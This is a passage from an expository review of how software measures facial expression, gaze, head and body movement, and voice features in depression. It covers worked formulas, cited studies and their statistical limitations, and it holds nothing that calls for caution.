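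A threshold can also exaggerate a small change. If the same patient returned and made the same movements a fifth more weakly, her average intensity would fall from 1.15 to 0.92. But at a threshold of 2.0, her smile count would fall from two to zero, because her strongest smile would reach only 1.92. A clinician who read that she did not smile would imagine a much larger change. A new camera angle or a dimmer room could also lower the estimated intensity, even if her expression had not changed.

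*Quantifying dynamic facial expressions under naturalistic conditions* gives a related reason for trusting changes in intensity more than yes-or-no detection, which is that the cut-off for counting a movement as present may shift with lighting, head angle, age and sex. Averages can also mislead, because a faint, constant 1.15 for ten seconds has the same average as the two distinct smiles above. The researchers therefore split each curve into slow and fast movement, which let them tell a smile, where the lip corners rise and stay up, from a giggle, where they bob up and down.

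### Whether movements reveal emotions

Describing a patient as happy for two seconds because their lip corners rose is an inference from movement to emotion, and researchers disagree about when software may make it. Many programs do, including FaceReader, which gives its scores names such as "happy" and "disgusted". The usual method is to infer each emotion from a combination of action units: 6 and 12 for happiness, and 1 (which raises the inner brow), 4 and 15 for sadness.

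The case for inferring emotion from facial movements goes back to Charles Darwin and, a century later, to Ekman, who argued that a few basic emotions have characteristic expressions shared by people everywhere. There is evidence that people's faces respond similarly to the same events. In *Quantifying dynamic facial expressions under naturalistic conditions*, 27 healthy adults watched four minutes of short emotional clips. Patterns containing action units 6 and 12 appeared mainly during the happy clips, and at some moments 93% of the viewers showed the same pattern. Clinicians also routinely infer emotion from faces, for example when they describe affect in a mental status examination.

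In the 2019 review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues make the best-known case against inferring emotion from facial expressions. They accept that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but argue that expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and that one facial configuration can accompany several emotions. For example, in *Capturing omega sign in the clinical assessment of depression by deep learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) list sadness, anger, anxiety, confusion and fear among the emotions that accompany action unit 4, and add that people also frown during mental or physical effort. A patient trying to remember when her sleep got worse may lower her brow simply because she is concentrating.

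The film-clip study also supports this side. People laughing at stand-up comedy moved their eyebrows in ways that the recipes associate with sadness, so a program using those recipes could assign some sadness to a person who is laughing. The agreement among viewers is weaker support for reading emotions in an interview than it first appears, because the researchers knew which clip was playing, and interviewers have no such clip to go by. Girard, Yermol and colleagues (2025) want clinics to use these methods more, but accept in *Computational Analysis of Expressive Behavior in Clinical Assessment* that context can complicate the interpretation of behaviour.

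It is safer for a clinical summary to report the movement and when it happened, because the clinician was in the conversation and can judge what it meant.

### What changes in depression

*Nonverbal Social Withdrawal in Depression* (Girard, Cohn and colleagues, 2014), the study behind the social-withdrawal explanation, filmed the same 33 patients repeatedly over the course of treatment and compared interviews in which their symptoms were severe with those in which they were milder. Comparing each patient with themselves removes differences between patients in resting face, age and habitual expressiveness. The effects of time are harder to remove, because by the later interviews patients had usually improved but were also more used to the procedure, and either could make them smile more.

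Human coders found that action units 12 and 15 decreased with severe symptoms and that action unit 14 increased. Girard and colleagues also ran an automatic system on the videos. They reported that it agreed closely with the coders and showed the same pattern, and suggested that it might be ready to replace hand coding. Guan and Yin add that the automatic system's difference for action unit 12 was not statistically significant. This does not mean that the two methods contradicted each other, since with 33 patients a slightly noisier measurement can easily make a clear difference uncertain. But a clinic would report action unit 12 as smiling, and the evidence for its decrease in this study comes from the human coders.

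Later accounts have also changed the meaning of the results. Girard and colleagues interpreted action units 12 and 15 as "affiliative", meaning that they invite contact, and 14, a tightening of the lip corners, as "non-affiliative". For 15, this differs from the standard interpretation, in which turned-down lips indicate sadness. *Digital assessment of nonverbal behaviors forecasts first onset of depression* then cites the group's work as showing more "contempt and embarrassment" in depression, which describes the tightening of the lip corners as two emotions.

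Reduced smiling is the most consistent finding, and it appears outside interviews too. *Quantifying dynamic facial expressions under naturalistic conditions* compared 30 patients with melancholic depression, a subtype with marked psychomotor change and loss of pleasure, with 38 healthy controls. Everyone watched two minutes of stand-up comedy, a sad film clip, and a German weather report in which the presenter cannot stop laughing. During the comedy, the patients showed less of action unit 12 and more of action unit 4 than the controls (*p* < 0.0001 for both). The patients' levels of these two action units during the comedy did not differ significantly from the controls' levels during the sad film.

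The researchers also used a statistical model to sort each moment into one of eight recurring facial patterns. Patients were less likely than controls to go from smiling to laughing, and more likely to go from laughing back to an almost motionless expression. Counting smiles alone would not reveal this difference. Medication is a serious alternative explanation. Among those whose medication was known, 85% of the patients and 7% of the controls were taking a psychiatric drug, and a third of the patients were on antipsychotics, which can stiffen the face.

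*Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony* partly addresses this by comparing depressed people with each other. The 30 melancholic and 40 non-melancholic participants had similar medication profiles and watched a comedian for 20 minutes. The melancholic group showed less of six action units, including 6, 12 and 14. The differences narrowly remained significant after correction for multiple testing (adjusted *p* values of 0.026 to 0.044). The melancholic group was also more severely depressed, scoring 29.6 against 22.0 on a 60-point clinician-rated scale, so the differences could reflect severity as much as subtype. Participants in both comedy studies watched alone, whereas patients in a clinical interview may also smile out of politeness.

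Depressed patients also smiled less in less controlled recordings. Kayış and colleagues found fewer smiles and more neutral expressions among depressed patients in interviews recorded with camera glasses. In *Multimodal digital assessment of depression with actigraphy and app in Hong Kong*, 54 patients and 42 controls each submitted an average of about 15 usable videos through an app. The patients again showed less action unit 12 and more action unit 4. The increase in action unit 4 was clear only in patients who were still ill, and those in remission looked much like the controls.

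Chen, Li and colleagues, from the same Hong Kong project, studied the brow in more detail. In the *omega sign*, the inner brows rise while the brows draw together, and the skin between them folds into a shape like the Greek letter Ω. Darwin described it in 1872 as an expression of grief and anxiety, and doctors once regarded it as a sign of melancholia. The researchers distinguished a *static* sign, wrinkles visible at rest, from a *dynamic* sign, wrinkles that appear or deepen during an interview. Full omegas were rare, so they mostly measured vertical lines between the brows. They trained a neural network on 4,883 photographs that one researcher had labelled by hand, so that it classified images directly as showing the sign or not, without estimating action units.

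The static sign appeared in 24.3% of 230 patients and 16.0% of 188 controls. After adjustment for age, sex, income and other factors, the odds ratio was 1.84, and the confidence interval (0.99 to 3.44) just included 1, which would mean no difference. The sign was much more common among the 22 patients who also had generalised anxiety disorder (45.5%), but with so few people the estimate is very uncertain. Among patients, the sign was associated with older age and male sex but not with current severity or length of illness, so a resting wrinkle cannot help a clinician follow a patient from one visit to the next.

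Chen and colleagues measured the dynamic sign as the share of interview frames in which it was present, in recordings of 242 patients and 185 controls. The two groups barely differed, at 9.3% and 7.9% (*p* = 0.88), but most of the patients had mild depression or were in remission. In the 63 with moderate to severe depression, the sign was present in 13.4% of frames, compared with 7.8% in the other patients. In a 20-minute interview, that is about 2.7 minutes of furrowing compared with 1.6. Individuals varied so widely, however, that the share of frames correlated only weakly with the Hamilton score (*r* = 0.13) and accounted for less than 2% of the variation in severity between patients.

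The researcher who labelled the photographs knew who was depressed, and may have been quicker to see a faint line on a patient's face. The network could have learned the same bias. This risk is reduced because 3,890 of the photographs came from a public collection gathered from social networks, which included no diagnoses.

Other findings on the brow are harder to reconcile. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* summarises reviews that report both fewer eyebrow movements and more frowning in depression. Both could be true if patients keep their brows lowered for long periods. The treatment studies that Ettore and colleagues review also disagree. In one, 40 patients frowned less as they improved, but the comparison of 100 patients described earlier found no significant change in frowning after treatment.

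Findings conflict most for action unit 14 (dimpling). It increased with severity in Girard's interviews, both in the 33 patients and in an earlier study of 18, but was lower in melancholic patients watching comedy. The setting may explain this, because dimpling tends to accompany a broad smile during a joke and may have more to do with tension when the questions concern guilt. However, *Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system* also found less of action unit 14 in people with depressive symptoms than in controls. That result does not fit the explanation, because participants in this small study talked with an animated interviewer. Findings for action unit 15 are also inconsistent. It decreased with severity in Girard's interviews but rose at scattered moments in melancholic patients watching the sad film.

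Small samples probably account for some of these reversals. Mao, Wu and Chen (2023), in *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis*, found 25 studies based on facial data, and the median dataset had 49 participants. In a sample that small, a few unusually expressive controls could reverse the result for an action unit that appears only briefly.

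## Measuring gaze, head movement, posture and gesture

Software can also use the same video to estimate the angle of the patient's head, the direction of the eyes, and the positions of the arms, hands and legs. Clinicians use the same signs when they describe a patient as slowed, restless or avoiding eye contact.

### Head angles and gaze from one camera

Three angles describe how a head is turned. *Pitch* changes in a nod, *yaw* in a shake of the head, and *roll* when an ear tips towards a shoulder. One camera gives only a flat image, so software compares it with a three-dimensional model of a face. Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues, in *Head Pose and Movement Analysis as an Indicator of Depression*, tracked 68 landmarks on each face and matched 46 of them to points on such a model. A program then searched for the rotation that would make the model's points land on the observed ones. The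 result is a 3 × 3 grid of numbers called a rotation matrix. Writing r₃₂ for the number in row 3, column 2, the angles are:

pitch = arctan(r₃₂ / r₃₃)

yaw = arctan(r₂₁ / r₁₁)

roll = arctan(r₃₁ / √(r₃₂² + r₃₃²))

These formulas depend on the axis convention, which differs between tools. In Kayış and colleagues' recordings, the gaze program's "pitch" output gave horizontal rather than vertical direction.

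Head angles alone do not show where someone is looking, because a patient can lower her head and still look up at the clinician. Kayış and colleagues used L2CS-Net, a neural network that estimates horizontal and vertical gaze angles from an image of the face. They counted gaze as "centre" if it pointed within about 10 degrees to either side of the camera on the clinician's glasses and within 20 degrees above or below it. At their distance of 100 cm, those limits reach almost 18 cm to each side and about 36 cm up or down, so a patient staring at the clinician's collar would count as looking at the centre. The indicator is better described as gaze towards the interviewer than as eye contact.

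On a video call the problem is worse, because the software has no information about where the clinician's face appears on the patient's screen. Suppose a patient sits 60 cm from a laptop and the clinician's eyes appear 10 cm below the lens. When the patient looks into those eyes, the camera records a gaze about 9 degrees down. If the clinician's window is also 15 cm to one side, the gaze is 14 degrees to that side, and software with a 10-degree threshold classifies it as looking away. A patient who looks straight into the lens seems to make eye contact but cannot be looking at the clinician's face. Kayış and colleagues suggest a short calibration for remote visits, in which the patient looks left, centre and right. The calibration would help until the patient moved the window or the laptop.

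### How far and how fast the head moves

Amplitude describes how far the head moves and velocity how fast. For an angle θ measured *f* times a second, one common definition is:

amplitude = largest θ − smallest θ

speed at frame *t* = |θₜ − θₜ₋₁| × *f*

In an invented example, a patient nods and the pitch of the head, measured ten times a second, is 0, −2, −5, −8, −9, −7, −4, −1, 0, 0, 0 degrees. The amplitude is 9 degrees. The head turns through a total of 18 degrees, down and back, so its average speed over the second is 18 degrees a second, with a peak of 30. If a slowed patient took two seconds to make the same nod, the amplitude would still be 9 degrees but the average speed would fall to 9 degrees a second. A patient who nodded half as deeply in one second would have the same average speed. A clinician who wants to know whether movements are slow or small therefore needs both amplitude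 and average speed.

Small tracking errors can inflate measured head speed. If the estimated angle of a motionless head changes by half a degree between frames, at 30 frames a second the software records 15 degrees a second, almost as much as for the nod. Smoothing the angles before calculating speed removes most of this error.

Some programs measure the head's position in space instead of its angles. They compute the distance moved between frames:

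distance = √((xₜ − xₜ₋₁)² + (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² + (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)²)

This distance also grows when the patient sways or shifts in the chair, so it partly measures the body.

### Finding the shoulders, elbows and hands

Body-pose software such as OpenPose uses a neural network to estimate, for every part of the image, how likely it is to contain a given joint. It takes the likeliest spots as *keypoints* and links them into a skeleton. OpenPose treats each frame separately, so the keypoints jump about. Lin, Orton and colleagues, in *Looking At The Body*, filled the gaps by interpolation, smoothed the paths and then averaged the distance that the keypoints of one body region moved between frames:

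movement at frame *t* = (1/*n*) × Σ ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖

Here *n* is the number of keypoints in the region, and pₜ is the position of one keypoint in frame *t*. The unit is pixels, so the same hand wave scores higher if the patient sits closer to the camera, unless the software divides by a length such as shoulder width.

Lin and colleagues defined a "gesture" as any sustained movement above a threshold, ending after about a second below it. This definition includes leg jiggling. Clinicians usually mean *illustrative gestures*, the hand movements that accompany speech, and to count those the software must also detect when the patient is talking.

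To detect self-touching, the program drew boxes around the hands, face, arms and legs and treated overlaps as contact, so a hand held in front of the face could be counted as touching it. The program ignored contact shorter than 100 frames, or about four seconds, except between hand and face. When OpenPose lost track of the hands because they crossed, the researchers followed small patches of the image from frame to frame and trained a classifier to separate moving hands from resting ones. The classifier's labels matched human labels on 83% to 90% of the clips.

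| Indicator | How software can compute it | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking down or away | Frames with gaze beyond a set angle from the clinician's face, divided by all tracked frames | Not knowing where the clinician's face is |
| Head-movement speed | Degrees turned per second, after smoothing | Tracking errors, or a camera that moves |
| Leaning | Change in the angle of the line from hips to shoulders, or in the size of the face if the hips are out of view | A patient who moves the chair |
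| Illustrative gestures per minute | Separate movements of a free hand while the patient speaks, divided by minutes of speech | Scratching, or the wrong speaker label |
| Self-touching | Share of time a hand overlaps another body part, or the average length of each contact | A hand in front of the body |
| Leg movement | Share of time the knees or feet keep moving | A desk that hides the legs |

The Hamilton scale scores retardation and agitation separately. Slow head movement, few gestures and long still periods could support a rating of retardation, while leg movement and self-touching could support one of agitation. A single measure of total movement loses this distinction. If half of a patient group move their heads at 6 degrees a second because they are slowed, and the other half at 18 because they are agitated, the group average is 12, the same as for controls who all move at 12. The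 automatic studies below mostly compare movement with diagnoses or total scores, so they do not establish that slow head movement corresponds to clinicians' ratings of retardation.

### Gaze in depressed and distressed people

Scherer, Stratou and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Behavior Descriptors for Psychological Disorder Analysis*, studied 111 people interviewed face to face by a human for DAIC, the parent collection of DAIC-WOZ. The participants' scores for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress were so closely correlated (above 0.8) that the researchers combined them into a measure of general distress. They then compared the most distressed third with the least distressed third.

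The distressed group looked further down on average, with an eye gaze of 8.9 degrees on the software's vertical scale against 13.7 for the others (*p* = 0.01). Their heads were also about 3 degrees lower (*p* = 0.04). The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction, and the head result would not be significant under the usual two-tailed test. Leaving out the middle third also makes the groups look more different than they would in a clinic. When Scherer and colleagues divided the same people by depression alone, neither difference was significant (*p* = 0.16 for the eyes and 0.20 for the head). Looking down in these interviews is weak evidence of depression in particular, and a difference of a few degrees is much smaller than the lowered gaze a clinician would notice.

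Kayış and colleagues found a much larger difference. They compared 44 patients with 41 healthy controls of similar age and sex. None had recently taken psychiatric medication, which rules out recent medication as an explanation. The patients looked towards the interviewer for an average of 13.5 seconds in each 30-second segment, and the controls for 19.2 seconds, a gap of more than one standard deviation (*d* ≈ −1.16, *p* < 0.001). However, some of the controls worked at the hospital and may have been more at ease with a clinician.

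Kayış and colleagues tested 15 features. To limit chance findings from running so many tests, they set a stricter significance threshold within each of five groups of related features. Centre gaze, smiling duration (*p* = 0.005) and happy expression (*p* = 0.001) passed. Longer gaze to the right, longer blinks, more neutral expressions and less smiling at the interviewer did not. If the researchers had corrected for all 15 tests together, only centre gaze and happy expression would have passed. A classifier using the features identified 84.7% of participants correctly (95% confidence interval 75.5% to 90.8%).

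### Why findings on head movement conflict

The best-known result is that depressed people move their heads less and more slowly. Alghowinem and colleagues compared 30 severely depressed patients with 30 controls who answered the same questions, including one about good news and one about bad news. The patients' fastest nodding movements were slower than the controls' (*p* = 0.01), and the patients held their heads still for longer between turns to the side (*p* = 0.03). They also looked down for longer at a time, particularly when talking about good news.

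The researchers tested 100 features without correcting for the number of tests. About five would have reached *p* = 0.05 by chance, and nine did over the whole interview. The patients' answers also lasted longer, 309 minutes in total against the controls' 200, so the patients had more time to produce one very long glance to the right, one of the reported differences. Length cannot explain the controls' faster peak movements, because the controls had less recorded time in which to produce an extreme value.

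The software counted a frame as looking down only if the angle exceeded that person's average by more than one standard deviation. It would therefore record few episodes for a patient who hung her head throughout the interview, because her average would already be a downward angle.

Girard and colleagues also saw smaller and slower head movements when patients' symptoms were severe. Gahalawat, Bilalpur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Validity of Head Motion Patterns as Generalisable Depression Biomarkers*, cite earlier work by Jyoti Joshi and colleagues that found fewer head movements and more static positions. They learned 16 typical patterns from five-second stretches of healthy or mildly affected people's head angles, then measured how badly those patterns fitted each new person, a method that does not rely on speed. They tested it on German, Australian and American recordings. On the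 German set, their model's estimates of a 0-to-63 depression questionnaire score were off by 5.7 points on average. For comparison, the band for moderate depression on the same questionnaire is only nine points wide in Kayış and colleagues' study.

Kayış and colleagues found no significant difference between patients and controls in total head movement (*p* = 0.42) or the number of rapid movements (*p* = 0.84). They point out that most of their patients were moderately rather than severely depressed, and that controls who keep looking at the interviewer have less reason to turn their heads. The camera moved with the clinician's head, which may also have hidden a difference. They calculated total movement by summing frame-to-frame changes, which tracking errors inflate, and recommend filtering out such errors in future work.

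Head movement may also reflect anxiety. *Measuring anxiety levels with head motion patterns* used the speed, acceleration and angle of head movements in interviews with severely depressed patients to estimate clinicians' ratings of their anxiety, with an average error of 0.35 points. Two equally depressed patients could therefore move their heads quite differently if one was much more anxious.

The clearest opposite result comes from people who were not yet depressed. In *Digital assessment of nonverbal behaviors forecasts first onset of depression*, researchers filmed diagnostic interviews with 359 girls aged 13 to 15 who had never had a depressive disorder. Over the next three years, 70 of them developed one. FaceReader measured the girls' facial movements and head position. Those who later became depressed had moved their heads more than the others, although the researchers had expected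 them to move less. They had also lowered their brows and dropped their jaws more.

The researchers suggest that the extra movement may be agitation, which could be an early sign of risk in adolescence. Another explanation they consider is that girls with more problems had more distressing things to talk about in the interview. If that explains the movement, it might disappear with neutral questions.

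Behaviour alone separated the girls who became depressed from the others with an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen girl who became depressed above one who did not, and 0.5 is guessing. Adding questionnaires on depressive symptoms and rumination, the habit of dwelling on distress, raised it to 0.78. At a low cut-off, the combined model identified 90% of future cases but flagged 65% of the girls. Of the about 233 girls flagged, 63 (27%) became depressed, compared with 20% of the whole sample. The study did not report a test on a separate group, where the figures would probably be lower. The researchers judged the behavioural effects too small to use alone.

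### Hands, legs and posture

No available software could reliably detect self-touching in 2013, so Scherer and colleagues had four students mark it by hand. Hand contacts, such as rubbing the hands or playing with the fingers, lasted an average of 4.0 seconds in distressed people and 2.5 seconds in the others (*p* < 0.01). The difference between people with and without depression was smaller, at 3.9 against 3.0 seconds (*p* = 0.05). Leg fidgeting also lasted longer in distressed people, but the difference for depression was not significant (*p* = 0.09). These are average durations, so they do not show whether distressed people touched themselves more often. Lin and colleagues' program would have discarded many of these contacts because it only counts those lasting at least four seconds.

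Lin and colleagues tested their program on 35 volunteers with high or low distress. Most were recruited through a university. Total body movement alone was a poor guide to depression scores, with an F1 of 0.34. The full set of 20 movement features reached 0.67, and the best combination, which included fidgeting, reached 0.83. The researchers chose that combination by searching through many on the same 35 people, so 0.83 is almost certainly too high. More head and leg movement was associated with more depression, the opposite of what would be expected if depression slowed movement. The volunteers were not psychiatric patients, and restlessness may be more typical of mild distress than of severe depression.

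Fidgeting may still be related to depression, not only to anxiety. In *Fidgeting behavior during psychotherapy*, raters who did not know the diagnoses coded videos of 33 patients with social anxiety disorder. The 12 who were also depressed made more irregular hand movements per minute than the other 21.

*Non-verbal behaviours as predictors for treatment response* (Grant, Vitkauskaite and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 studies that filmed or observed patients at least twice. Of the 14 that measured broad categories of behaviour in depression, five found more head movement as patients improved, two found more gesturing and three found more self-touching. One Dutch group produced all three self-touching results and three of the five head movement results, so the findings are less independent than the counts suggest. They also conflict with an older study of 47 patients in the same review, in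 which brief self-touching and restless posture decreased after treatment.

Findings on gesture can conflict even within a single study. In one of the Dutch studies, patients who improved gestured more than the others over two weeks but less over ten. There is even less evidence on posture. The review includes a study of 13 inpatients who spent more time moving and moved more parts of the body together as they recovered, but the researchers coded their posture and limbs by hand.

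Gesture and posture are the least studied of the channels. Orton (2020), in *Vision based body gesture meta features for Affective Computing*, attributes this to the difficulty of extracting the body from video and a lack of suitable data. *Turning data into better mental health* (Moukaddam, Sano and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies that did use body movement. In 2013, Joshi, Dhall and colleagues combined the angles of body parts with overall motion to detect depression, and a later group used the speed and acceleration of the body to sort interviews into severe, mild and remitted depression. Few others can attempt this, because a video call usually shows only the head and shoulders, and hands drop below the frame, cross or disappear behind a desk.

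Privacy also limits the data, because full-body videos of people discussing their mental health are hard to share. Public collections therefore usually offer features of the face, speech and text, as Lin and colleagues note. In the interviews that Scherer and colleagues studied, participants sat about seven feet from the interviewer so that a depth sensor could record their whole bodies. But the released DAIC-WOZ data, which most other researchers use, do not cover the body.

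## Measuring the voice

Unlike the patient's hands and legs, the voice comes through in almost every recorded interview, and researchers have studied it more than any other signal. Mao and colleagues counted 140 studies that used sound to detect depression, against 25 that used the face. Psychiatrists described the depressed voice long before anyone could measure it. Emil Kraepelin wrote in 1921 that depressed patients speak quietly, slowly and monotonously and may fall silent in the middle of a sentence (quoted in Yamamoto, Takamiya and colleagues, 2020, *Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features*).

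### How depression could change speech

A speaker pushes air from the lungs through the larynx, where two bands of tissue, the vocal folds, open and close roughly 100 times a second in a deep male voice and 200 in a typical female one. That rate sets the *pitch* of the voice, and the air pressure below the folds largely sets its loudness. The throat, mouth and nose then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, which turns the buzz from the folds into vowels. The speaker does all this while working out what to say next, and *An examination of the language construct in NIMH's research domain criteria* points out that the jaw, lips, tongue and vocal folds have to coordinate to the millisecond.

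Depression could interfere at any of these stages. Slow thinking would lengthen the silences between phrases, and slow muscles would stretch the sounds. Low arousal could reduce breath pressure, making the voice quieter and flatter. Predictions for the vocal folds conflict. *Association between acoustic speech features and non-severe levels of anxiety and depression* attributes a narrower pitch range to increased muscle tension, which tightens the folds and would make the voice sound tight. Quatieri and Malyska (2012), in *Vocal-Source Biomarkers for Depression*, suggest instead that motor slowing reduces the tension, so that the folds close poorly and air leaks through, which would make the voice breathy.

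### Timing

Timing measurements need only a word count and the moments at which each person starts and stops speaking. The usual ones are:

speech rate = words ÷ length of the answer, including pauses

articulation rate = words ÷ time spent speaking, excluding pauses

pause share = total pause time ÷ length of the answer

response delay = start of the answer − end of the question

Some researchers count syllables instead of words. Speech latency is also called response delay. Suppose an interviewer asks how a patient has been sleeping, and the patient gives this answer.

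| Seconds after the question ends | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.4 | Silence | 1.4 s |
| 1.4–2.6 | "Not very well, really." | 1.2 s |
| 2.6–4.1 | Pause | 1.5 s |
| 4.1–5.5 | "I wake up at four" | 1.4 s |
| 5.5–5.8 | Pause | 0.3 s |
| 5.8–7.6 | "and then I just lie there" | 1.8 s |
| 7.6–9.8 | Pause | 2.2 s |
| 9.8–11.4 | "until it gets light." | 1.6 s |

The response delay is 1.4 seconds. The answer lasts 10 seconds and contains 19 words, which gives a speech rate of 114 words a minute. The patient speaks for 6 of those seconds, so the articulation rate is 190 words a minute. Pauses take up the other 4 seconds, or 40% of the answer.

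If a patient speaks more slowly at a later interview, the cause could be longer sounds or longer pauses, and speech rate alone does not distinguish between them.

| | Speech rate | Articulation rate | Pause share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 114 | 190 | 40% |
| Sounds 20% longer | 102 | 158 | 36% |
| Pauses 30% longer | 102 | 190 | 46% |

Stretching speech sounds lowers the pause share, because the same pauses take up less of a longer answer. A patient with purely muscular slowing could therefore look better on this measurement than she did before.

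The results also depend on how long a silence must last to count as a pause. With a minimum of half a second, the 0.3-second gap in the example would count as speech, and the average pause would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 seconds. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, set the minimum at a tenth of a second. When their healthy participants told a story about a bad event, the software found an average of about 80 pauses in 31 seconds. Most of these must have been gaps between words or syllables, which a clinician would not notice. "More pauses" may therefore mean something quite different in one study than in another.

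### Pitch and loudness

Software measures pitch in hertz (Hz), the number of vocal-fold cycles per second, but people hear ratios. Researchers therefore convert it to semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys:

semitones above a reference = 12 × log₂(pitch ÷ reference pitch)

A man whose voice moves between 100 and 120 Hz and a woman whose voice moves between 200 and 240 Hz both cover 3.2 semitones, although her range in hertz is twice as wide. The usual measure of monotony is the standard deviation of pitch in semitones, which is low for a flat voice. Pitch software can hide this flatness because it sometimes reports double or half the true pitch, an error of 12 semitones. If it doubled the pitch in one slice of the recording out of fifty, a voice with a true standard deviation of 2.0 semitones would measure 2.6.

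Loudness is usually expressed in decibels:

level = 20 × log₁₀(sound pressure ÷ reference pressure)

The average sound level of a patient's speech depends on how far the patient sits from the microphone. The standard deviation of the level, measured only while the patient is speaking, is less affected by distance. Moving the microphone further away lowers every value by about the same number of decibels, so the standard deviation stays about the same as long as the patient stays put and the device does not adjust its recording volume.

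### Voice quality

A healthy voice repeats almost exactly from one vocal-fold cycle to the next. Three measurements describe how far it departs from that regularity. Jitter concerns the length of each cycle and shimmer its strength:

jitter = 100 × average change in length between neighbouring cycles ÷ average length

shimmer = 100 × average change in strength between neighbouring cycles ÷ average strength

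Cycles lasting 8.0, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.0 milliseconds change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.13, so the jitter is about 1.7%. The *harmonics-to-noise ratio* (HNR) compares the regular part of the sound with the hiss of escaping air:

HNR = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the regular part ÷ energy of the noise)

At 20 decibels, the regular part carries 100 times as much energy as the noise. Hoarse and breathy voices score lower.

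Quatieri and Malyska illustrate all three measures with one patient's recordings of the vowel "ee", made six weeks apart during treatment. Shimmer fell from 16.8% to 5.8% and jitter from 1.2% to 0.6%, while HNR rose from 13.5 to 34.2 decibels. The researchers used held vowels because these measures are most accurate when the voice is steady. An ordinary interview contains few steady vowels, and the voicemail comparison showed that a phone line alone can more than double shimmer.

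### Spectral features and eGeMAPS

Spectral measurements show how a sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Some measure formants, the resonances of vowels, and others describe how bright or dull a voice sounds. The *alpha ratio* compares the energy between 50 and 1,000 Hz with the energy between 1,000 and 5,000 Hz. *Spectral slope* is how steeply energy changes with frequency within a band. The difference in level between the first two harmonics (at the voice's basic frequency and twice that frequency) tends to be larger when the voice is breathy.

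*Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients* (MFCCs) are more abstract. The software divides the sound into frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear spaces them, takes the logarithm of the energy *E* in each band, and measures how closely the resulting curve matches a series of wave shapes. With *M* bands, coefficient number *k* is:

c(k) = Σ log(E_m) × cos(πk(m − 0.5) ÷ M), summed over the bands m = 1 to M

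The first coefficient mostly reflects the balance between low and high frequencies. Later ones describe finer ripples in the curve that have no everyday name.

Speech researchers compile such measurements into standard sets so that different laboratories compute the same things. One widely used set, the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (eGeMAPS), reduces a recording to 88 numbers, mostly averages and measures of spread for pitch, loudness, jitter, shimmer, harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR), formants and spectral balance.

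In *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, a review of 68 studies, Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026) sort vocal measurements by whether a clinician could make sense of them. They class speech rate, pauses, pitch and loudness as directly interpretable. Jitter, shimmer, harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) and formants have to be measured by computer but correspond to something audible, such as roughness. They class mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) as purely technical.

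### Learned speech representations

Neural networks can also learn their own features for describing a voice. A network such as WavLM trains on large amounts of unlabelled speech by filling in hidden stretches. This teaches it to turn sound into embeddings, the same kind of number lists that speaker diarization uses to tell voices apart. Jiang and colleagues used WavLM to turn each second of a patient's speech into 1,024 numbers. At that rate, ten minutes of speech would yield more than 600,000. They condensed the numbers into averages and other statistics before training a classifier.

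These lists may predict better than a set like eGeMAPS because they can hold information that no one thought to define. They did not predict better in Jiang and colleagues' 73 remote interviews, where features from models built for a specific task outperformed those from general-purpose networks across face, voice and language. On E-DAIC, models given only the audio estimate severity with almost no accuracy.

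Uy and colleagues class embeddings, like MFCCs, as purely technical, so even an accurate one would be awkward to include in a clinical summary. If the software reports a 1.4-second response delay, a clinician can check it by playing the recording, but no one can hear a change in the 512th of an embedding's 1,024 numbers.

### Timing and severity

Researchers have tracked pauses through treatment since well before digital recording. In *Decrease in speech pause times with treatment of endogenous depression*, Greden and Carroll (1980) recorded seven depressed inpatients counting from one to ten, using a voice-operated relay to print the sound and silence on paper. The pauses shortened with treatment. Counting takes almost no planning, so searching for words is unlikely to explain the longer pauses during illness. In *Vocal Indicators of Mood Change in Depression*, Ellgring and Scherer (1996)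 compared how 16 patients spoke in clinical interviews during depression and after recovery. The patients spoke faster and with shorter pauses once they had recovered.

James Mundt's studies recorded speech by telephone, used Hamilton scores and included more patients. The first followed 35 people through six weeks of treatment. According to *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, those who improved spoke faster and paused less by the end, while the others showed no such change. However, Quatieri and Malyska put the correlations with severity at no more than about 0.2 in either direction, so each measurement accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in severity. Averages may hide stronger effects on particular sounds. *Phonologically-based biomarkers for major depressive disorder* reports significant correlations between the length of individual speech sounds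 and Hamilton scores, ranging from 0.19 to 0.47 in size, but the largest are probably exaggerated because many sounds were tested.

Mundt, Vogel and colleagues (2012), in *Vocal acoustic biomarkers of depression severity and treatment response*, then tested the earlier findings in 105 adults during a four-week drug trial. Ettore and colleagues cite this trial for the link between severity and slow speech. Patients called an automated line and recited the alphabet, counted, read a passage and held vowels. Statistical models from the first study predicted outcomes in this one, and patients who did not improve showed smaller vocal changes or changes in the opposite direction. *Listen Closely to Patient's Voice* (Psychiatric News, 2012) reports response rates of about 60% on the antidepressant sertraline and 40% on placebo. Because so many people improved on placebo, side effects are unlikely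 to explain all of the vocal difference between patients who improved and those who did not.

The psychologist Jeffrey Cohn, who also worked on the study of 33 patients' faces, co-wrote *Detecting Depression Severity from Vocal Prosody* (Yang, Fairbairn and Cohn, 2013), which used clinical interviews instead of phone tasks. The study followed 57 patients in a treatment trial, with Hamilton interviews every seven weeks. Patients' pauses became shorter and less variable as their depression lifted.

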